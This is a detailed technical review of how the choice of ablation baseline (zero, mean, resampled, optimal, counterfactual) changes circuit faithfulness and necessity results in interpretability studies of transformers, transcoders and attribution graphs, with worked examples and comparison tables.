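An earlier evaluation of automatic search methods used the circuit required under zero ablation as the reference, while the methods themselves searched with resampled values or approximations to them, so they appeared to miss true edges. Miller and colleagues changed the reference to the edges required under resampling and made all three methods work on edges. All three then recovered the circuits perfectly in both compiled models.

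They conclude that a set of prompts doesn't define a best circuit until researchers also choose an ablation and a metric. They recommend zero ablation if the Mary and John circuit should include the mechanism that decides a name comes next, and mean ablation if it only has to choose the right name once the context calls for one.

In online discussion of the work, one reader replied that if a question is clear enough, it has a correct ablation. For example, zero ablation is the correct choice for reproducing a behaviour from scratch. This is compatible with the paper's conclusion, but the difficulty is then in stating the question clearly, which few reports of a faithfulness score do.

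Another objection was that "mean ablation" is underspecified unless the dataset is given. Averaging over the task's own prompts preserves the information that a name comes next, while averaging over general web text mostly removes it, much as zero ablation does. The choice of dataset therefore defines the task as much as the choice between zero and mean ablation does.

Another question in the discussion was whether mean ablation is just an approximation to resampling. Suppose f(x, y) is the output when the circuit's values come from prompt x and all other values are y. Resampling many times and averaging the outputs gives E[f(x, y)], while mean ablation gives f(x, E[y]). These can differ if f is not linear in y. For example, if y is 0 or 10 with equal probability and a later unit computes ReLU(y − 5), the unit outputs 0 under mean ablation but 2.5 on average under resampling. A single resample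 takes no more compute than mean ablation, but it biases the output toward one particular wrong answer. Averaging over many resamples reduces that bias and keeps every replacement value realistic, but it requires many more runs.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, start from one question: how well could the model have done on the task without this component? They distinguish two ways in which ablation does damage. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried about the prompt. Spoofing is the insertion of other information, which may make the model treat the prompt as a different one or may conflict with what the remaining components supply. Only deletion reflects the component's importance, so they choose the constant that does the least damage:

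a* = arg min over a of E[ L( M(x with the component set to a), M(x) ) ]

M(x) is the model's output on prompt x, and the average is over the task's prompts. The loss L measures the distance from the full model's output, and their circuit experiments use KL divergence as L. There is no formula for a*, so they start from the task mean and improve it by gradient descent.

Optimal ablation provably never causes a higher average loss than any other method whose replacement value is independent of the prompt. The average loss of a random replacement is an average over the losses of constants, and no constant has a lower loss than a*, the one optimal ablation uses. The result covers zero ablation, mean ablation over the task and random resampling, but not counterfactual ablation, where the replacement value depends on the prompt and may reveal something about it.

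In practice, zero, resampling and mean ablation did far more damage than optimal ablation. For the median head or MLP in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task, the loss from optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation, 17.7% of the loss from resampling and 33.0% of the loss from mean ablation. Li and Janson attribute all of the excess to spoofing. The loss from optimal ablation was 88.9% of the loss from counterfactual ablation, which fits their view that a well-matched counterfactual also keeps spoofing low.

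Li and Janson then searched for circuits under each baseline. At 1,000 edges on the Mary and John task, the best circuits under optimal ablation had 32% lower loss than those under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling.

The baseline also changed how good the hand-made circuits looked. With the other three baselines, the search found circuits smaller than the hand-made Mary and John circuit, with 84% to 85% lower loss. For the greater-than circuit, the improvement was 70% to 84%. With optimal ablation, circuits of the same size as the hand-made ones improved on them by only 29% and 42%. Li and Janson count this in favour of their method because people built the hand-made circuits from a detailed understanding of the model. This argument is not very strong, because Shi and colleagues' tests cast doubt on the quality of those same circuits.

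Optimal ablation makes some verdicts more secure, though it doesn't settle which baseline to use. If a circuit fails a sufficiency test even with the best constants for its complement, it would also fail with zeros, task means or random resamples, at least when measured by the same loss. If ablating a circuit seriously damages performance even with optimal constants, the circuit is necessary under those other baselines too. Passing a sufficiency test is weaker evidence, because the experimenter has tuned the constants to make the circuit succeed. Li and Janson acknowledge that the constants may bring out mechanisms the model didn't previously use for the task, although they think this is unlikely when the task is complex, and that some spoofing may remain, because a component may have no value that represents "no information".

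The method is also impractical for edge-by-edge searches like ACDC. The best constants depend on which other components are ablated, so the experimenter has to refit them for every candidate circuit.

Optimal ablation and mean ablation don't work on a single prompt. Optimal ablation replaces a component with the constant that gives the lowest loss, and on one prompt that constant is the component's own value, since it reproduces the model's output exactly. The mean over one prompt is also that value, so neither method changes anything. Both need a wider set of prompts, even to test an attribution graph that explains only one of them.

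### Keeping a circuit and removing it

Newer comparisons suggest that the baseline matters more in sufficiency tests than in necessity tests. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes a tool that picks out the components behind a single prediction. Ablating these components with zero, mean and resampled values gave results that agreed to within seven percentage points. Ablating everything else preserved the prediction in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with resampled values.

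The likely reason is that keeping only the circuit replaces nearly all of the model's values, whereas removing a small circuit replaces few of them. A sufficiency test on a pruned attribution graph also replaces most of the values, so it is likely to be just as sensitive to the choice of baseline.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found that the baseline made similarly little difference when they removed circuits of heads and MLPs. Across five models and six tasks, the drops in accuracy from zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97. Their necessity measure, which subtracts the damage from ablating a random set of components of the same types, varied far more with the search method than with the baseline. It averaged 0.56 under zero ablation and 0.59 under mean ablation with one search method, and 0.11 and 0.14 with another.

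Removal results are not always so stable across baselines. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested how well ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone identifies the backup heads in the Mary and John circuit. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this ranking scored 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with resampled values and 0.753 with means. A ranking that accounts for joint ablations scored between 0.941 and 0.974 with every baseline. Single ablation is a poor test for backups whichever baseline is used, and a poor test seems to let the baseline influence the result more.

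Zero ablation was the most lenient baseline in *Through the Looking Glass*, but it can also be the harshest, as it was for the published circuits that Yu and colleagues tested. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, accuracy in the larger models collapsed almost completely under zero ablation, while mean ablation left an accuracy of 14% to 68%. Whether nodes or edges were ablated made an even bigger difference in that paper. In models with at least 410 million parameters, circuits kept 35% to 90% accuracy when zero ablation removed whole component outputs, but at most 0.5% when it removed edges.

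A finding can also disappear when the baseline changes. With resampled values, circuits in the same paper did slightly better on the group of prompts they came from than on other groups, and the difference was statistically significant in every model. With mean values, the difference wasn't significant in any model, and with zeros it vanished or reversed.

Zero ablation may be lenient for reasons that have little to do with the circuit. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) compares a circuit with other sets of heads, including one labelled "near-zero". With all other heads set to zero, the near-zero set retained about 70% of Llama-3B's accuracy, yet removing it reduced accuracy by only 5.6%. According to the paper, the set may be redundant with other heads, or zeroing the rest may remove heads that interfere with the answer. Mean and resampled values don't remove interfering heads in the same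 way.

The effect of resampling also depends on where the replacement values come from. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses mean ablation. In early experiments, patching in values from another prompt made good scores much easier to get, but the resulting circuits left out too much. Replacing values with samples from the whole training distribution set a much harder test than mean ablation. This makes sense if the patched values came from closely related prompts, because they would supply most of the information the circuit needs. Values from random training text would supply almost none of it and add a lot of irrelevant information.

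### Zero and mean values for sparse features

Zero is a more natural value for a transcoder feature than for an attention head. Most features are off on any given token, so later layers often run without any given feature's contribution. Setting the features to zero also leaves the transcoder's constant offset c in place, which partly addresses the usual objection to zero ablation.

But a feature can carry information even when it is inactive. If a feature means "this is a familiar name", its absence signals an unfamiliar name to the later layers, so zeroing it could switch on the "can't answer" features for Michael Jordan. In Li and Janson's terms, zeroing the feature is then spoofing as well as deletion.

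The number of ablated features also matters, because each feature is often off but they are not all off together. In the model with about 88 active features per token, a sufficiency test might leave only about nine active, which is unlikely to happen on ordinary text. Without the other features, an MLP layer's output is close to c, whereas its average reconstructed output is c + D z̄, where z̄ is the vector of average feature activations. The circuit may fail only because the average contribution D z̄ is missing.

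Mean ablation restores this term but can switch on individual features that were off. For example, a feature that fires at 10 on one token in a hundred has a mean of 0.1. Mean ablation sets it to 0.1 even on tokens where it would otherwise be off, and it may never have that value on real text. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, ran both kinds of ablation on sparse autoencoder features in four models. In Gemma-2 9B, the feature in 130 of the 457 feature–task pairs they selected had a noticeable estimated effect on the answer but never fired at the final position. In these cases, zero ablation changes nothing at the final position, while mean ablation adds the feature there.

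Counterfactual ablation needs similar care, because the two prompts activate different features. A feature active only on the original prompt has a counterfactual value of 0, so ablating it this way is the same as zero ablation. A feature active only on the counterfactual prompt has to be switched on. If the experimenter changes only the features in the original prompt's graph, the result is a mixture of zero and counterfactual ablation.

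### One feature, three verdicts

Suppose a model is completing a sum, and we measure its logit for the right number minus its logit for an ordinary word. One feature represents "this is a maths problem". Its activation is 10 on this prompt, 8 on average across the task and 9 on a counterfactual prompt with a different sum. Each unit of activation adds 0.3 to the logit difference.

- Zero ablation removes 10 × 0.3 = 3.0.
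- Mean ablation removes (10 − 8) × 0.3 = 0.6.
- Counterfactual ablation removes (10 − 9) × 0.3 = 0.3.

If the full logit difference is 4.0, the feature accounts for 75% of it under zero ablation and less than 8% under counterfactual ablation. It looks necessary in one experiment and nearly irrelevant in the other. (Optimal ablation would agree with mean ablation here if the loss were the squared error in the logit difference, since the mean is the constant that minimises squared error.)

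Suppose the remaining 1.0 comes from a feature for sums that end in 5, with an activation of 5 and an effect of 0.2 per unit. It fires on a tenth of the task's prompts, so its mean activation is 0.5, and it is off on the counterfactual prompt. We can compare two circuits, each with only one of the features.

| Baseline | Everything ablated | "Ends in 5" alone | Faithfulness score | "Maths problem" alone | Faithfulness score |
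|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| Mean | 2.5 | 3.4 | 0.60 | 3.1 | 0.40 |
| Counterfactual | 2.7 | 3.7 | 0.77 | 3.0 | 0.23 |

Switching from zero ablation to either of the other two baselines reverses the ranking of the circuits. Under zero ablation, the "maths problem" feature is the better explanation because it provides most of the increase in the probability of a number. Under the other two baselines, the complement already provides most of that increase, so the better circuit is the one that identifies this particular sum. Subtracting the fully ablated value doesn't remove the dependence on the baseline, because that value also changes with the baseline.

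Real features that many of a task's prompts share don't always matter this much, even under zero ablation. Li and Subramani built circuits from sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2 2B for the Mary and John task. Zeroing the 256 features shared by at least half of the prompts' circuits left accuracy at 100%. Zeroing each prompt's own top-scoring features made the right name at least 160,000 times less probable. They conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template and that the features that select the name vary by prompt.

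Two details of the experiment limit what it implies about features like "maths problem". The reconstruction errors kept their values from the normal run, so they could have preserved information about the template. The search also gave no score to any feature with the same activation on the original and corrupted prompts, so a completely constant feature could not have entered the circuits.

### Why attribution is closest to zero ablation

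An edge in an attribution graph has the weight aₛ · wₛₜ, which counts the source feature's whole activation. In the local replacement model, if we set feature s to a value r and hold all other features fixed, the input to target t changes by

−(aₛ − r) · wₛₜ

This equals the edge weight with the sign reversed when r = 0, but with any other baseline only part of the activation counts. In the example, the edge to the logit difference from the "maths problem" feature has a weight of 3.0, and the edge from "ends in 5" has a weight of 1.0. If pruning kept only the stronger edge, the circuit's faithfulness score would be 0.75 with a zero baseline and 0.23 with counterfactual values as the baseline.

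Guo and colleagues derive the corresponding result for a full model with a sparse autoencoder, where it holds only to first order. When they zeroed one feature at a time, activation times gradient correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91% to 97% of the ablations that had any effect, depending on the model. The approximation is less reliable for large changes. When they shifted a feature by five times its maximum activation, the measured effect differed from the linear prediction by more than half in 65% to 74% of cases. Ablating hundreds of features together is also a large change, so zero ablation does not closely match the graph as a whole, even though it is the baseline that best matches the graph's edges.

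Replacing aₛ with aₛ − r in every edge gives a graph for a different baseline. Edge attribution patching already multiplies a gradient by the difference in activation between two prompts. With a counterfactual baseline, the "maths problem" edge would shrink to 0.3 and the "ends in 5" edge would stay at 1.0. The graph would also need nodes for features that are active only on the counterfactual prompt.

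Changing the target can have a similar effect. If the graph starts from the difference between the logits for the right number and a wrong number, a feature that raises both equally has no direct edge to the target. The "maths problem" feature might then drop out of the graph even with ordinary edges, and zeroing it might have little effect on the measured behaviour.

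## What has been measured on feature circuits

Studies that test circuits made of features, instead of heads and MLPs, differ in almost every choice that can change the result, so their scores mean little without the details of each test.

### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, brought the faithfulness and complement scores to circuits of features. They worked with Pythia-70M and trained sparse autoencoders on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of every layer. An autoencoder splits a vector x into

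x = Σ fᵢ vᵢ + b + ε

where fᵢ is the activation of feature i, vᵢ is its direction, b is a constant and ε is the part that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. The two sides are exactly equal, so Marks and colleagues could treat features and errors alike as parts of the original model and ablate either kind. The errors held between 1% and 15% of the variance.

The task was subject–verb agreement in four types of sentence. In the simplest, a prompt such as "The parents" calls for "are", not "is". In a harder type, a relative clause separates the subject from its verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like". Marks and colleagues paired each prompt with one whose subject had the other grammatical number, used gradients to estimate how much each node affected the choice of verb, and kept the nodes above a threshold. They then set every other node to its average value at that token position.

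They did this only from layer 2 onwards, so the embeddings and the first two of the model's six layers always ran intact. They skipped the early layers because early features mostly respond to particular words, and the test sentences contained different words from the sentences used to find the circuit. The scores therefore don't test how the model gets from the word "parents" to the information that the subject is plural. An attribution graph explains one prompt and is tested on that same prompt, so this reason for skipping the early layers doesn't apply to it.

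On average, feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes recovered most of the model's performance, whereas neuron circuits needed about 1,500 nodes to recover half. The comparison somewhat favors features, because an error node is a vector and can carry far more information than one neuron. Marks and colleagues therefore repeated the test without error nodes. Removing those for the attention and MLP outputs reduced performance moderately, while removing those for the residual stream severely limited the score that a circuit of any size could reach.

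In tests of the complement, ablating only a few of the circuit's nodes eliminated the model's performance, even with every error node left in place. This resembles the AND system, in which each part fails alone, because the errors could not do the task without the features, and the features did it poorly without the residual-stream errors.

These low complement scores may not carry over to attribution graphs. At any depth, most of what the model has computed so far passes through the residual stream, so ablating a few features there can block many routes at once, including backup routes. Ablating a transcoder feature removes only what that feature adds to the stream, and another component can still add the same information.

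The circuit that Marks and colleagues interpreted had a much lower faithfulness score than their averages suggest. To keep the number of nodes manageable for the relative-clause sentences, they raised the threshold until 86 were left, and the resulting circuit scored 0.21. It contains an understandable procedure in which some features detect the subject's number and directly promote matching verbs, while others detect the clause boundary and help carry the number to the end of the clause. This account may well be correct, but it covers about a fifth of the model's preference.

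Marks and colleagues also ablated part of a circuit to remove one behaviour and keep another. They trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so that gender predicted profession perfectly. The classifier's circuit had 67 features, and they judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession. Setting those 55 to zero raised the classifier's accuracy on profession from 61.9% to 88.5% on a balanced set of biographies, and its agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. This result is more specific evidence than a low complement score, since general damage to the model would have lowered both numbers.

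The method has done less well on single predictions. In a post on LessWrong, David applied it to five prompts in GPT-2 small and found that the most important final feature matched the model's top token in only two. The features feeding into those two final features were hard to interpret. He reported no ablation scores, so the result is about how readable such circuits are and doesn't establish whether they are sufficient.

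### A replacement model with K features

*Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* (2026) reports a test much closer to the one needed for attribution graphs. Chen, He and Mesgarani used public cross-layer transcoders for Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B and restricted the replacement model to K features per prompt, counting a feature separately at each token position. On average, a prompt activates 4,188 features in the Llama model and 5,190 in the Gemma model.

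Their basic method ranks the features by a gradient estimate:

score of feature f at position t = Σ (Δa · W(s)) · g(s), summed over all places s that f writes to

Here Δa is the difference between the feature's activation on the original prompt and on a corrupted one, W(s) is its decoder vector for s, and g(s) is the gradient of the chosen metric at s. The features with the largest positive or negative scores are kept. The corrupted prompt is also used to compute the "everything ablated" term of the faithfulness score.

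On 2,000 prompts of the Mary and John type, the results were as follows, with standard deviations after the ± sign.

| K | Llama: faithfulness score | Llama: KL | Gemma: faithfulness score | Gemma: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.27 ± 0.17 | 1.33 | 0.29 ± 0.38 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.34 ± 0.17 | 1.13 | 0.39 ± 0.43 | 0.74 |
| 200 | 0.43 ± 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.55 ± 0.46 | 0.52 |
| 400 | 0.58 ± 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.74 ± 0.51 | 0.30 |
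| 800 | 0.76 ± 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.90 ± 0.52 | 0.15 |

A circuit of 200 features is too large for most people to read, and it recovers only about half of the preference for the right name. A circuit of 800 features recovers 0.76 of the preference in Llama and 0.90 in Gemma, but it uses 19% of the active features in Llama and 15% in Gemma. The Gemma figure is a poor guide to the result on any particular prompt, because one standard deviation either side of the mean runs from 0.38 to 1.42.

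Default influence pruning keeps roughly a tenth of a graph's nodes, which for these prompts would be 400 to 500 features. The pruned graph's score may not match the row for K = 400, because the two methods could keep quite different features. Influence is a share of absolute path strength on one prompt, while this ranking uses the difference between two prompts.

Chen and colleagues don't specify how they treated reconstruction errors or attention, and they report no faithfulness score with all features kept. It is therefore unclear how much of the shortfall at K = 200 comes from pruning and how much from the transcoders.

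**Random features.** Chen and colleagues drew features at random from those active on the prompt to show how concentrated the computation is. Matching the KL divergence of the 100 best-ranked features took about 4,000 random ones. They conclude that the vast majority of active features are causally irrelevant.

In the Llama model, 4,000 features are about 95% of all the active ones, so a random set of that size would include around 95 of the best 100. Yet it did no better than the 100 alone. If nearly all the other features were irrelevant, losing 5% of them at random should do little harm. The KL divergence of the chosen features also kept falling, from 1.13 at K = 100 to 0.22 at K = 800, so several hundred more features evidently matter. The random set may have done no better because features depend on each other, and it omits some that support or offset the ones it keeps.

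**Single features.** Chen and colleagues also ranked features by the measured effect of replacing each one alone. On average, only about 255 features per prompt had a non-zero effect in Llama and 185 in Gemma, or 6% and 4% of the active features. The ranking of the remaining features was effectively random. On Llama, this ranking's KL divergence fell only from 1.26 at K = 50 to 1.13 at K = 800, where the gradient ranking reached 0.22.

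Chen and colleagues attribute the zeros to redundancy and compensation among the features. For example, a feature for words beginning with "J" had an interaction (the quantity I from the discussion of necessity, applied to two features) of −0.375 with a feature for "Jacob", so the two were largely redundant. Its interaction with a feature for given names was +0.156, so that pair did more together than separately. When they took such interactions into account for features near the cutoff, the score at K = 50 rose from 0.27 to 0.30 on Llama and from 0.29 to 0.34 on Gemma. The adjustment made no difference from K = 200 upwards.

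Redundancy probably isn't the only cause of the zeros. If the original and corrupted prompts begin with the same words, every feature on those words has the same activation in both, so replacing one activation with the other can't change the output, however important the feature is. Zero ablation might have found effects for some of these features.

Given this finding, single ablations can't show that a graph is unnecessary, as in the OR system, so a necessity test has to ablate the whole graph at once. If redundancy really is common, the graph may fail even that test, because removing 200 features leaves about 4,000 others in Llama, and some of them may carry the same information. Chen and colleagues didn't report a complement score, so their experiments don't show whether this happens.

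### Circuits of neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* returned to the agreement task with Llama 3.1 8B and reached a very different conclusion about neurons. An MLP layer computes its neurons' activations, then multiplies them by a matrix to get its output. Marks and colleagues had treated each coordinate of that output as a neuron. The newer paper used the activations instead, and at similar scores its circuits were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates in the same model.

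Circuits of neurons were still somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features until the paper also changed the attribution method, to RelP. RelP multiplies the change in a neuron's activation by a gradient from a linearised copy of the model. In this copy, attention patterns, normalisation divisors and part of the activation function are held constant, much as in a local replacement model. With RelP, about 200 neurons had nearly perfect faithfulness and complement scores.

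The test was stricter than PIE's in some respects. It used 300 pairs of prompts to find each circuit and 40 new pairs to score it. It also ran the original model, replacing the activations of ablated neurons with means. So a linear approximation with frozen attention can find a set of units that is both sufficient and necessary in the original model, at least on a simple task. This is encouraging for attribution graphs, which rely on a similar approximation.

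However, the claim covers only the MLPs. The graph contained no attention heads, so all of them kept running in every test, including the one that ablated the whole graph. Attention has to carry the subject's number to the position of the verb, and the tests don't check that step. Wang and colleagues' circuit, by contrast, contained only attention heads, and their tests left the MLPs running.

An appendix repeats part of the experiment with zero ablation, using circuits found without paired prompts. Neuron activations again gave the smallest circuits, and RelP again did better than integrated gradients. The appendix presents these results only as curves, so the count of about 200 neurons applies to mean ablation on paired prompts.

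Testing edges was harder than testing nodes. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, the paper kept the strongest edges between them and ablated the rest. Reaching a faithfulness score above 0.8 took roughly 100,000 edges, whereas a circuit of 200 neurons has at most 19,900 pairs. A near-perfect score for a set of nodes therefore doesn't mean that a short list of connections explains how they work together. Edges scored by direct effects alone did better in this test than edges whose scores also included effects through other neurons, which supports the use of direct effects in attribution graphs.

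#### Why the scores can't be compared with PIE's

The two experiments have little in common, so they don't support the conclusion that 200 neurons explain nearly everything while 200 transcoder features explain only half.

| | Neuron circuits | PIE |
|---|---|---|
| Task | subject–verb agreement | choosing between two names |
| Model that ran | original Llama 3.1 8B | replacement models for Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B |
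| Choice of units | once per task, scored on new prompts | separately for each prompt |
| Ablation baseline | mean over the dataset | corrupted prompt |
| Reconstruction errors | none | treatment not specified |

Choosing new features for every prompt should help PIE, while running a replacement model should hurt it. Agreement also depends only on whether a word is singular or plural, whereas the name task requires the model to work out which of two arbitrary names to repeat. It is therefore impossible to tell from these numbers how much of the gap comes from the units. The neuron paper's own comparison with autoencoder features is fair because it uses the same task, model and baseline, but it doesn't include transcoders.

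Transcoder features and neurons may also be less different than their names suggest. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 open transcoders and found many features whose encoder and decoder vectors both closely match a single neuron. In late layers, these "neuron features" often account for about half or more of all feature activations. In attribution graphs for all but one of the transcoders, they made up at least 40% of the nodes in the last third of the layers.

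Shabalin and Piotrowski report one ablation that bears on necessity. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found matching features in the transcoders, and removing those features' contributions lowered accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. The features are clearly important, but this is not a complement score because there is no accuracy for a fully ablated model to compare it with.

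As their main evidence on faithfulness, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the derivatives of a transcoder with those of the MLP it replaces and found an average similarity of about 0.3. The neuron features alone reached the same value, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05. Many features in an attribution graph may therefore not correspond to anything the MLP does locally. But derivatives describe the effects of very small changes, so they may not predict the effect of a change as large as ablating hundreds of features. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that they didn't test faithfulness under interventions.

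### Matched controls for attribution graphs

If ablating the features in a graph destroys the behaviour, ablating the same number of other features might have done so too. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) provides the kind of control that can rule this out, although in an experiment on steering.

They built attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B on prompts such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". They then checked how each feature responded to a few related prompts and grouped the features under labels such as "Texas" or "Say (Austin)". To test the labels, they suppressed the groups for the original state, amplified those for a second state and checked whether the model named the second state's capital. They let attention change during these interventions.

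The suppression went further than ablation by adding −2 times a feature's normal contribution, which left a net contribution of −1 times normal. The amplification added 20 times the normal contribution by default, with a search over other strengths when that failed.

One control used random features from outside all the labelled groups, with the same number in each layer. The other used the features with the most influence in the graph, regardless of label, up to the same total influence. The table gives the share of attempts that produced the intended answer.

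| Questions | Pairs | Labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Company founders | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Painters | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The percentages for labelled groups are somewhat inflated because Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of groups for each pair and counted the best, while the random control had three draws. This can't explain a gap as large as 72.8% versus 0.7%, but it makes the result for painters less impressive.

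They also compared their groups with a hand-labelled set of features for the Dallas prompt. The hand-labelled set had 21 features and changed the answer to Austin for 38 of the 49 other states. The automatic groups had 458 features and changed it for 40, although their graph completeness score was 0.83, against 0.70 for the hand-labelled set. Both versions used the automatic groups to suppress the original state, so the comparison only covers the features that promote Austin.

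The poor results for the most influential features don't mean that influence pruning selects bad circuits. Many of these features may be needed for any answer to such a question, for instance because they represent that the answer should be a capital. A circuit might fail a sufficiency test without them, even though amplifying them won't change the answer from Sacramento to Austin.

The most useful finding for necessity tests is a methodological lesson from Birardi and Paulo. In three of the four domains, the random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled ones did, without steering the model towards anything in particular. A model can evidently lose an answer because of general disruption. Some of that disruption may have come from amplifying random features rather than suppressing them, so pure ablation might disrupt the model less. Still, the complement score of a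 pruned graph needs to be compared with scores for random sets of the same size and distribution over layers, like those Shi and colleagues used for circuits of larger components.

### Keeping and dropping layers in a vision model

Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, tested both sufficiency and necessity, but with whole layers as the units. They trained cross-layer transcoders for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The transcoder reconstructs the output of the last MLP as a sum of 12 terms, each containing the contributions of all features from one layer. For every image, they ranked the terms by

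⟨cᵢ, ŷ⟩ / ‖ŷ‖²

where cᵢ is the term from layer i and ŷ is the full reconstruction. The ratio is the share of the reconstruction that the term supplies along its direction, and the 12 shares sum to 1.

They then replace the last MLP's output with the reconstruction, setting some terms to zero and leaving out the reconstruction error. The table shows the accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/32 on three image datasets, with the KL divergence from the original model in brackets.

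| Images | Original model | All 12 terms | Without the top term | Only the top four terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | 80.42% | 80.54% (0.007) | 74.94% (0.232) | 80.56% (0.011) |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.65% | 61.31% (0.010) | 59.68% (0.080) | 59.96% (0.071) |
| COCO | 43.12% | 43.26% (0.010) | 42.98% (0.162) | 43.02% (0.016) |

On ImageNet-100, keeping the top four terms worked as well as keeping twelve, and removing the top term lowered accuracy by more than five percentage points. On CIFAR-100, keeping the top four was hardly better than removing the top one. On COCO, accuracy barely changed in either test, but the KL divergence was ten times higher without the top term. Removing that term changed the model's probabilities without often changing its top prediction, so a test based on accuracy alone would have missed the difference.

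Chatzoudis and colleagues take these results as evidence of necessity and sufficiency. But they don't report the accuracy with all 12 terms set to zero. Without that figure, we can't compute a faithfulness score or rule out that the last MLP hardly matters for accuracy on COCO. They also don't compare the top term with a random one. The ranking favours terms that make up much of the output, so we would expect removing the top one to do some damage.

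The other 11 MLPs ran normally, so the test is far less demanding than running a feature circuit in a full replacement model. When transcoders replaced all 12 MLPs for every token, accuracy on ImageNet-100 fell from 80.42% to 68.90% before any pruning. Replacing them only for the token that summarises the image did not reduce accuracy. A feature circuit tested in the full replacement model would therefore start with accuracy more than 11 points below the original model's.

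### The test still missing from these studies

None of these experiments prunes an attribution graph with the standard influence algorithm, then ablates either everything outside the pruned graph or everything in it and measures what remains. PIE ablates the features outside its selected set, but it selects features with its own ranking. Birardi and Paulo start from influence-pruned graphs but steer the model with selected groups of features.

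| Study | Model and task | How the test ran | Circuit kept | Circuit removed or changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Pythia-70M, subject–verb agreement | means by position, from layer 2 onwards; errors were nodes | most of the performance with under 100 nodes; 0.21 for the 86-node circuit | performance gone after ablating a few nodes |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B, Mary and John task | replacement model, corrupted-prompt baseline; errors not specified | 0.43 and 0.55 at K = 200; 0.76 and 0.90 at K = 800 | no complement score |
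| *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* | Llama 3.1 8B, subject–verb agreement | original model, mean ablation of MLP neurons; no errors | near 1 with about 200 neurons | near 0 with about 200 neurons |
| Birardi and Paulo | Gemma-2-2B, factual questions | suppression and amplification, attention free | not tested | intended answer in 18.9% to 77.8% of swaps; random features 0.0% to 7.6% |
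| Chatzoudis and colleagues | CLIP ViT-B/32, ImageNet-100 | terms of the last MLP output set to zero; error left out | 80.56% accuracy with four of 12 terms | 74.94% accuracy without the top term |

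## Where graph scores and ablation tests disagree

Researchers usually report the graph completeness score and the replacement score in place of the missing test. Ameisen and colleagues introduced both as "softer" measures of sufficiency, and *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) also calls them sufficiency metrics. But the scores measure how much of a graph comes from error nodes, not whether its features would produce the behaviour on their own.

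### Two ways to count the errors

Both scores rely on influence, which is a node's share of the path strength leading to the logits, calculated using the absolute value of every edge weight.

replacement score = T / (T + E)

Here T is the combined influence of the token nodes and E is that of the error nodes.

graph completeness score = Σ I(t) · (1 − ε(t)) / Σ I(t), summed over all feature and logit nodes t

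I(t) is the influence of node t, or its probability if t is a logit, and ε(t) is the share of t's absolute input that comes directly from error nodes.

In the made-up graph from the explanation of pruning, the token x has an influence of 0.825 and the error node e has 0.175, so the replacement score is 0.825. Only feature f receives input from e, which supplies a fifth of f's total input. The graph completeness score is therefore (0.875 × 0.8 + 0.5 + 1) / (0.875 + 0.5 + 1) = 0.926.

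A random walk makes the difference clearer. Start at the logit and step backwards along one of its incoming edges, choosing each with a probability equal to its share of the absolute input. Repeat until you reach a token or an error node, since these have no inputs. The replacement score is the probability of ending at a token. The graph completeness score is the proportion of steps, over many walks, that don't land on an error node. If the average walk takes N steps, then

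graph completeness score = 1 − (1 − replacement score) / N

because a walk can land on an error node only once. If a path starts at an error node and passes through five features, the replacement score counts the whole path as missing. The graph completeness score counts one missing step out of six, which is why Ameisen and colleagues describe it as giving partial credit.

Neither score penalizes a graph for leaving attention patterns unexplained. A graph for the "Aunt Sally" prompt could score close to 1 on both without explaining why the model attended to "Sally".

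Ameisen and colleagues compare two graphs for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which their 18-layer model completes with "telephone". The last column of the table is calculated with the formula above.

| Transcoders | Graph completeness score | Replacement score | Implied steps per walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 | 1.95 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 | 2.9 |

The chance of landing on an error node at each step is nearly the same in both graphs, at 0.20 and 0.22. Most of the gap in the replacement score comes from path length, because a longer path has more places where an error can enter. This fits the Copenhagen prompt, where paths from tokens to logits had an average length of 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. If the original model builds up the signal over several layers, part of the cross-layer graph's higher score comes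 from leaving those steps out.

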